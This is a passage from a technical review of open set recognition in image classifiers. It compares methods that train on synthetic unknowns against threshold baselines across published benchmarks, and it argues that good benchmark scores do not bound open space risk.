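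The error bound needs more. Sharma and Mourya rescale every feature vector to the same length, which leaves only its direction. They then assume that unknown inputs are spread over the directions almost evenly, so that the share of unknowns in any round cap on the sphere differs from the cap's share under a uniform distribution by at most $\delta$ (for caps no larger than half the sphere). The probability of accepting an unknown is then at most

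$$C\,e^{-(d-1)t^2/2} + C\delta, \qquad t = \frac{1-\theta^2}{1+\theta^2/(C-1)},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The first term shrinks quickly as $d$ grows, because a cap around a prototype covers a vanishing share of a high-dimensional sphere. With eight classes, $\theta = 0.5$ and perfectly even unknowns, 27 features bring the bound below 1%. But if $\delta$ is only 0.01, the second term adds 8 percentage points, and no increase in $d$ removes them.

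Known-class data cannot be used to estimate $\delta$, which describes the features of unknown inputs. Sharma and Mourya's procedure for estimating it starts by collecting unknown examples. It checks only a random selection of directions, so it could miss the worst one. When they applied it to 1,500 perfectly even synthetic unknowns with 16 features, it returned 0.044, purely from sampling noise. With eight classes, a $\delta$ of that size would make the second term 35%.

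There are also reasons to doubt the assumption. Training pulls features towards the prototypes, and Sharma and Mourya acknowledge that learned features can develop directions aligned with them. A letter made of the same strokes as a digit may well have features close to that digit's prototype.

The formula was checked on 5,000 synthetic unknowns drawn uniformly from the sphere. With four classes and $\theta = 0.2$, the classifier accepted 10.5% of them when there were three features, 0.9% with five, and none with eight or more. By the $3/n$ rule, zero acceptances in 5,000 draws gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.06% on the acceptance rate, but only for unknowns drawn uniformly from the sphere.

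Sharma and Mourya also analyse training with background examples. If the training loss on these examples reaches zero, each one has at least a certain distance ratio. If the known examples are also close enough to their prototypes, some threshold separates them from the background examples. The result would also apply to synthetic unknowns used as the background, but they state that it concerns only the examples used in training and does not by itself guarantee that the model will reject future unknown classes.

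## What experiments with synthetic unknowns show

Theory doesn't establish how often a classifier trained on synthetic unknowns accepts inputs from new classes, so researchers count errors on test images. Their usual scores measure how well the classifier separates two sets of images, not the volume of space it accepts.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen known input gets a higher acceptance score than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 50% is chance level and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the percentage of unknown inputs that the classifier accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs. Neither score measures whether accepted known inputs get the right label. Some researchers therefore report the correct classification rate, the share of known inputs that the classifier both accepts and labels correctly, at a fixed rate of false acceptances.

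### Early tests on handwriting

Ge and colleagues tested G-OpenMax on two handwriting datasets. On MNIST, six digits were known and up to four others appeared only in the test. On HASYv2, a set of handwritten symbols, 60 classes were known and 35 unknown. Their cleanest comparison is between two ordinary softmax classifiers, only one of which trained on generated images as an extra class. As the number of unknown digits grew, the F-measure of the classifier trained without generated images fell rapidly. The other classifier's F-measure fell much less, and with all four unknown digits in the test it was about the same as OpenMax's.

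Generated images also helped on HASYv2. Ge and colleagues had expected a larger gain there than on digits, because more classes allow more varied mixtures, but the generated symbols were of poor quality. A single generator was hard to train on all 60 classes, so they trained several, each on 20 randomly chosen classes.

These results show that synthetic unknowns can help a classifier reject characters that resemble the ones it was trained to recognize. They provide no evidence about distant inputs, which Ge and colleagues excluded by assumption.

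### Replacing real outliers

Koch, Riess and Köhler, in *LORD*, compared synthetic and real negatives directly. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs whose 100 classes form 20 groups. Twelve groups were known, four supplied real outliers for training, and four appeared only in the test. They made synthetic unknowns by mixing the features of two known examples from different classes in nearly equal parts.

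The experiments also tested separately whether a classifier rejects new images from the classes that supplied its outliers and whether it rejects classes it has never seen. With real outliers, the correct classification rate rose by as much as 30 percentage points when the test included the outlier classes. Gains on new classes were generally smaller, and a nearest-neighbour classifier got worse on CIFAR-100.

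Whether mixtures could replace real outliers depended on the classifier:

- With the Extreme Value Machine, mixtures worked as well as real outliers or better.
- A neural network with a reject class did not benefit. One that learned to give negatives equal probabilities improved by up to 4%, mainly at false acceptance rates above 1%. At 1%, its correct classification rate got worse for some amounts of generated data.
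- The nearest-neighbour classifier got worse until Koch and colleagues discarded mixtures that lay close to the average of a known class. Its AUROC then improved by up to 3.4%.
- One type of support vector machine gained about 1.2% in AUROC, but its correct classification rates were erratic and tended to fall.

The success with the Extreme Value Machine is consistent with how the model accepts inputs. With Euclidean distance, it accepts only points inside balls around training examples, so synthetic unknowns only have to shrink them. Mixtures that lie between the classes are well placed to do this.

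However, the features came from a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that this network had seen all the CIFAR-100 classes. They argue that the test is still open set because the image resolutions differ, fine-tuning makes networks forget, and the final classifier never trains on ImageNet. Still, the features may separate the "unknown" classes better than features learned only from the known classes would.

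### A larger comparison on ImageNet

In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) built three tests from ImageNet. In the easy test, the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown classes include vehicles, devices and food. In the middle test, the known classes are breeds of hunting dog and the unknown classes are other four-legged animals. In the hard test, the known and unknown classes come from the same categories. Each test also includes real outliers from classes similar to the known ones.

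The table gives the correct classification rate on known inputs when the classifier accepts 10% of inputs from the unknown classes.

| Training negatives | Method | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Threshold on confidence | 55.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| None | Threshold on the largest logit | 65.6% | 50.1% | 51.9% |
| Mixed features | PROSER | 58.5% | 47.4% | 51.8% |
| Real outliers | Reject class | 54.7% | 39.7% | 54.9% |
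| Real outliers | Equal probabilities | 66.7% | 47.6% | 56.8% |
| Both | Equal probabilities, then PROSER | 68.7% | 50.2% | 55.8% |

PROSER, which trains on mixed features, beats a confidence threshold by more than 3 points on the easy and middle tests but loses by about 2 on the hard one. A threshold on the largest logit, which needs no negatives, beats PROSER on the easy and middle tests and matches it on the hard one. The ranking can change at stricter thresholds. When the classifier may accept only 1% of unknown inputs, PROSER scores 24.6% on the hard test, compared with 21.1% for the logit threshold.

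This test of synthetic unknowns is imperfect. Bisgin and colleagues wrote their own version of PROSER and left most of its settings at their defaults. They also used images from the real outlier classes to choose its number of reject outputs, so model selection gave PROSER some information about the real outliers.

Dhamija and colleagues proposed the equal-probability method in 2018 for training on real outliers. It beats a reject class in all three tests, but most of its benefit is limited to classes like those it trained on. Compared with ordinary training with the same confidence threshold, it improves the correct classification rate by 22 to 27 points when the test unknowns are new images from the outlier classes, and by 11.7, 3.6 and 2.8 points when they come from unseen classes. Training on real outliers therefore also leaves gaps in practice, and the gain is smallest where known and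 unknown classes are most alike.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult also co-wrote the 2019 survey that describes open space risk as unbounded after such training. The two positions are compatible, because a method can reduce errors on photographs without limiting the volume it accepts.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, and Bisgin and colleagues strongly discourage using it for open set recognition. On their easy test, a logit threshold on the network with a reject class has a higher AUROC than OpenMax on the same network (96.8% versus 91.5%). But if the classifier may accept only one unknown input in a thousand, the logit threshold correctly classifies 2.3% of known inputs, while OpenMax correctly classifies 31.1%.

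### Strong classifiers without synthetic unknowns

According to *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), Vaze and colleagues argued in 2022 that open set recognition needs only a good ordinary classifier with a threshold on its largest logit. The logit threshold's results against PROSER support this view, but Bisgin and colleagues think the view is too strong because other methods perform better at some thresholds.

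Newer results support the broader point that classifier quality matters a great deal. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) used networks trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. Their unknowns came from several image sets, including NINCO, whose creators took care to exclude ImageNet objects. They chose each threshold in advance on other images, then measured accuracy on known and unknown images together.

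| Network | Confidence threshold | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an older design | 67.5% | 69.3% |
| Hiera-H, a recent one | 74.4% | 78.8% |

Replacing the network raises the score with the confidence threshold by 6.9 points, while keeping the older network and replacing the threshold with COSTARR raises it by only 1.8. Part of the 6.9-point gain is unrelated to unknown classes, because the stronger network also labels more known images correctly.

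Neither COSTARR nor GHOST trains on generated unknowns. Both take a finished network and compute a new acceptance score from its features. GHOST records the mean $\mu_d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$ of each feature for each class. For a new input with features $\varphi_d$, it divides the largest logit $l$ by the total deviation from the predicted class:

$$\gamma = \frac{l}{\sum_d |\varphi_d - \mu_d|/\sigma_d}.$$

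With one of the networks in the experiments, GHOST has an FPR95 of 47% on NINCO, compared with 65% for a confidence threshold and 62% for a logit threshold.

Rabinowitz and colleagues say that a threshold on $\gamma$ is consistent with formal open set theory, in which the score must fall with distance from the class mean. However, the logit is a weighted sum of the features, so it can grow as fast as the denominator of $\gamma$. If one feature $d$ increases without limit and the predicted class gives it a positive weight $w_d$, then $\gamma$ tends to $w_d \sigma_d$, not to zero.

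This limit can exceed a realistic threshold. With 1,280 normally distributed features, a typical known input deviates by about 0.8 standard deviations per feature, so the denominator is about 1,020. If its logit is 9, its score is only 0.009. If $w_d \sigma_d$ exceeds the threshold for even one feature, the rule accepts an infinite cone of feature vectors.

COSTARR has a similar gap. Its score is the largest logit, rescaled and capped at 1, times a similarity that depends only on the angle between the features and a class mean. Multiplying the features of a typical known input by a million leaves the angle unchanged and raises the logit to its cap, so the score does not fall. Both methods improve on older ones in these benchmarks, but the form of their scores does not bound open space risk in feature space.

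### Recent generators

BOOD has produced the largest recent gains for synthetic unknowns. It pushes features across the boundary between two known classes and decodes them into images. Liao and colleagues report these average FPR95 values (lower is better), using CIFAR-100 or 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes.

| Method | Synthetic unknowns | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | No | 80.15% | 48.08% |
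| Energy threshold | No | 80.19% | 48.68% |
| Adversarial generator of Lee and colleagues | Yes | 87.36% | 85.42% |
| VOS | Yes | 73.98% | 49.02% |
| NPOS | Yes | 46.68% | 44.00% |
| Dream-OOD | Yes | 40.31% | 38.76% |
| BOOD | Yes | 10.67% | 35.37% |

Synthetic unknowns do not always improve results. The adversarial generator did worse than a plain confidence threshold on both datasets. VOS beat the energy threshold by about 6 points on CIFAR-100 but not on ImageNet-100. NPOS, which drops the assumption that each class is Gaussian, did much better than VOS on CIFAR-100.

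BOOD's improvement over Dream-OOD is much larger on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet-100, where it is only 3.39 points. The CIFAR-100 average combines very different results. BOOD accepted 0.22% of the images in one set of scenes, 5.42% of house numbers and 40.55% of the images in Places365, another set of scenes. Because BOOD and Dream-OOD use pretrained image models, their results do not show what a generator fitted only to the known classes could achieve.

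Karzanov and Detyniecki object that tests like these are too easy, because the unknown images have little in common with the known classes. They tested their method, Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis (GCOS), on unknowns from the same domain as the training data. These are the FPR95 values:

| Method | Coloured digits | Dog breeds | Industrial parts | Retina images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
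| No synthetic unknowns | 32.50% | 80.00% | 27.69% | 81.50% |
| VOS | 18.50% | 5.00% | 70.77% | 80.00% |
| Dream-OOD | 25.50% | 80.00% | 27.69% | 89.00% |
| NCIS, an extension of Dream-OOD | 24.50% | 10.00% | 3.08% | 85.50% |
| GCOS | 1.00% | 0.00% | 23.08% | 73.00% |

GCOS has the lowest rate on three of the four datasets, but it still accepts 73% of the retina images that show other eye diseases. Only the dog and retina tests involve new classes. The unknown digits are known digits in new colours, and the unknown industrial parts are damaged specimens of known ones. Under the definition of open set recognition used here, rejecting a red 3 would be a mistake because it still belongs to a known class.

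The perfect score on dog breeds also needs caution. Karzanov and Detyniecki list 856 images of unknown breeds, but the 5.00% rate they give for VOS does not correspond to a whole number of those images. All five rates in that column are multiples of 5%, so they presumably come from a smaller sample, perhaps as few as 20 images. With 20 images, 0% would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Other methods in the same comparison have rates such as 96.96%, which matches 830 of the 856 images, so the rows may not all use the same sample.

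### Results that cannot be combined

BOOD and GCOS cannot be ranked by BOOD's lower rate on one dataset or GCOS's rate of zero on another, because their experiments used different known classes, unknown images and networks. VOS and Dream-OOD appear in both comparisons, and their order reverses. On CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD accepts 40.31% of unknowns and VOS accepts 73.98%, while on dog breeds Dream-OOD accepts 80% and VOS accepts 5%.

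The GHOST and COSTARR experiments used much larger networks than the ImageNet-100 experiments, and ten times as many known classes. Bisgin and colleagues also used ImageNet, but they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on a different selection of classes for each test. Differences between these papers' results are therefore weak evidence about the value of synthetic unknowns. The useful comparisons are between the same network with and without synthetic unknowns in a single experiment.

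Some test sets also contain known classes by mistake. An audit by Bitterwolf and others, cited by Rabinowitz and colleagues in the COSTARR paper, found that 59.5% of the Places images and 20% of the Textures images overlapped with the standard ImageNet classes. Correctly accepting such an image counts as an error. Liao and colleagues used both sets in their ImageNet-100 test, though the overlap should be smaller with only 100 known classes.

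### Why a good score does not bound the risk

Rejectors A and B, from the example with two mirrored clusters, would both get perfect scores on a typical benchmark. Suppose the test unknowns lie up to 6 units from zero or between 14 and 18. Both rejectors accept all the known examples and reject all these unknowns, so each has an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0%. But A has no open space risk, while B accepts everything beyond 19. Their scores are the same because the benchmark has no test points beyond 19.

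Image benchmarks leave far larger gaps. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, balls of radius 1 around 100,000 test images together cover less than $10^{-3460}$ of the image cube's volume.

For GCOS, we can go further and show that a good score coexists with infinite risk in feature space. In their main results, Karzanov and Detyniecki accept an input when its energy is low, that is, when

$$\log \sum_k e^{w_k \cdot z + b_k} > \tau,$$

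where $z$ is the feature vector and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and bias for class $k$. The left-hand side is always larger than any single logit. So the rule accepts every feature vector with $w_k \cdot z + b_k > \tau$, which is an entire half-space unless $w_k$ is zero. Synthetic unknowns can turn or shift this half-space, but they cannot make its volume finite. (Real images have bounded pixel values and so reach only a bounded part of the feature space.)

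Conversely, the density threshold on CIFAR-10 photographs strictly limits the accepted volume but has a very high FPR95, because it accepts most photographs of house numbers.

Karzanov and Detyniecki also tried a decision rule based on conformal prediction. It formally guarantees a limit on how often the classifier rejects known inputs, but not on how often it accepts unknown ones. On dog breeds, FPR95 rose from 0% with the energy threshold to 100% with this rule. They attribute the increase to the small number of held-out examples.

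If a classifier accepts none of a benchmark's $n$ independently drawn unknown images, the $3/n$ rule bounds its error rate on inputs drawn in the same way. The bound does not apply to unknown inputs from other sources.

### Tests that would reach open space

If inputs have no fixed range, as with some sensor readings, the simplest test is to multiply known examples by 10, 100 and 1,000 and count how many the classifier still accepts. For images, the feature vectors can be multiplied instead. The two-dimensional test by Vernekar and colleagues covered only points within a square.

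Random noise is a more controversial test. Bisgin and colleagues say that noise images show nothing about how a method handles unknown classes, which is a fair objection to using them to estimate error rates. Uniform noise can still detect a classifier that accepts a large share of the image cube, but not one that accepts only the tiny shares that matter in high dimensions.

A search is a stricter test than random sampling. It starts from a rejected point, follows the gradient that raises the score of a known class, and stays at least $r$ away from every training example. If the search ends at an accepted point, the classifier has made a mistake in open space. Meinke and Hein used a similar search around noise images. Failing to find an accepted point is much weaker evidence, because the search may have started in the wrong place or got stuck.

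For a ReLU network with a reject class, one can set the biases to zero and search over directions instead. If a known class outscores the reject class in even one direction, the risk is infinite. For rejector B, a single evaluation in either direction would show that its risk is infinite, although no test point between −18 and 18 could.

### What a user will meet

In use, a classifier of dog breeds will be given photographs of cats, cars and unfamiliar breeds, not random arrays of pixels, so such photographs are a better test than points drawn uniformly from a cube. This is a good reason to measure errors on natural images, and it explains why a method with infinite open space risk can still be the best choice for an application.

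The experiments give limited reason to trust the published averages. BOOD's rate of false acceptances on CIFAR-100 ranged from 0.22% to 40.55% depending on the test set, and a user does not know which of these sets the real unknowns will resemble. The proportion of unknowns also matters. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 inputs are unknown, and a classifier accepts 95% of known inputs and 10.67% of unknown ones, which is BOOD's average rate. It will accept 95 known inputs and about 96 unknown ones, so about half of its acceptances will be wrong.

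The reply also assumes that nobody chooses inputs to fool the classifier. Someone who wants a face recognition system to accept a stranger can try altered images until one works. The average error on ordinary photographs is a poor predictor of how long that would take.
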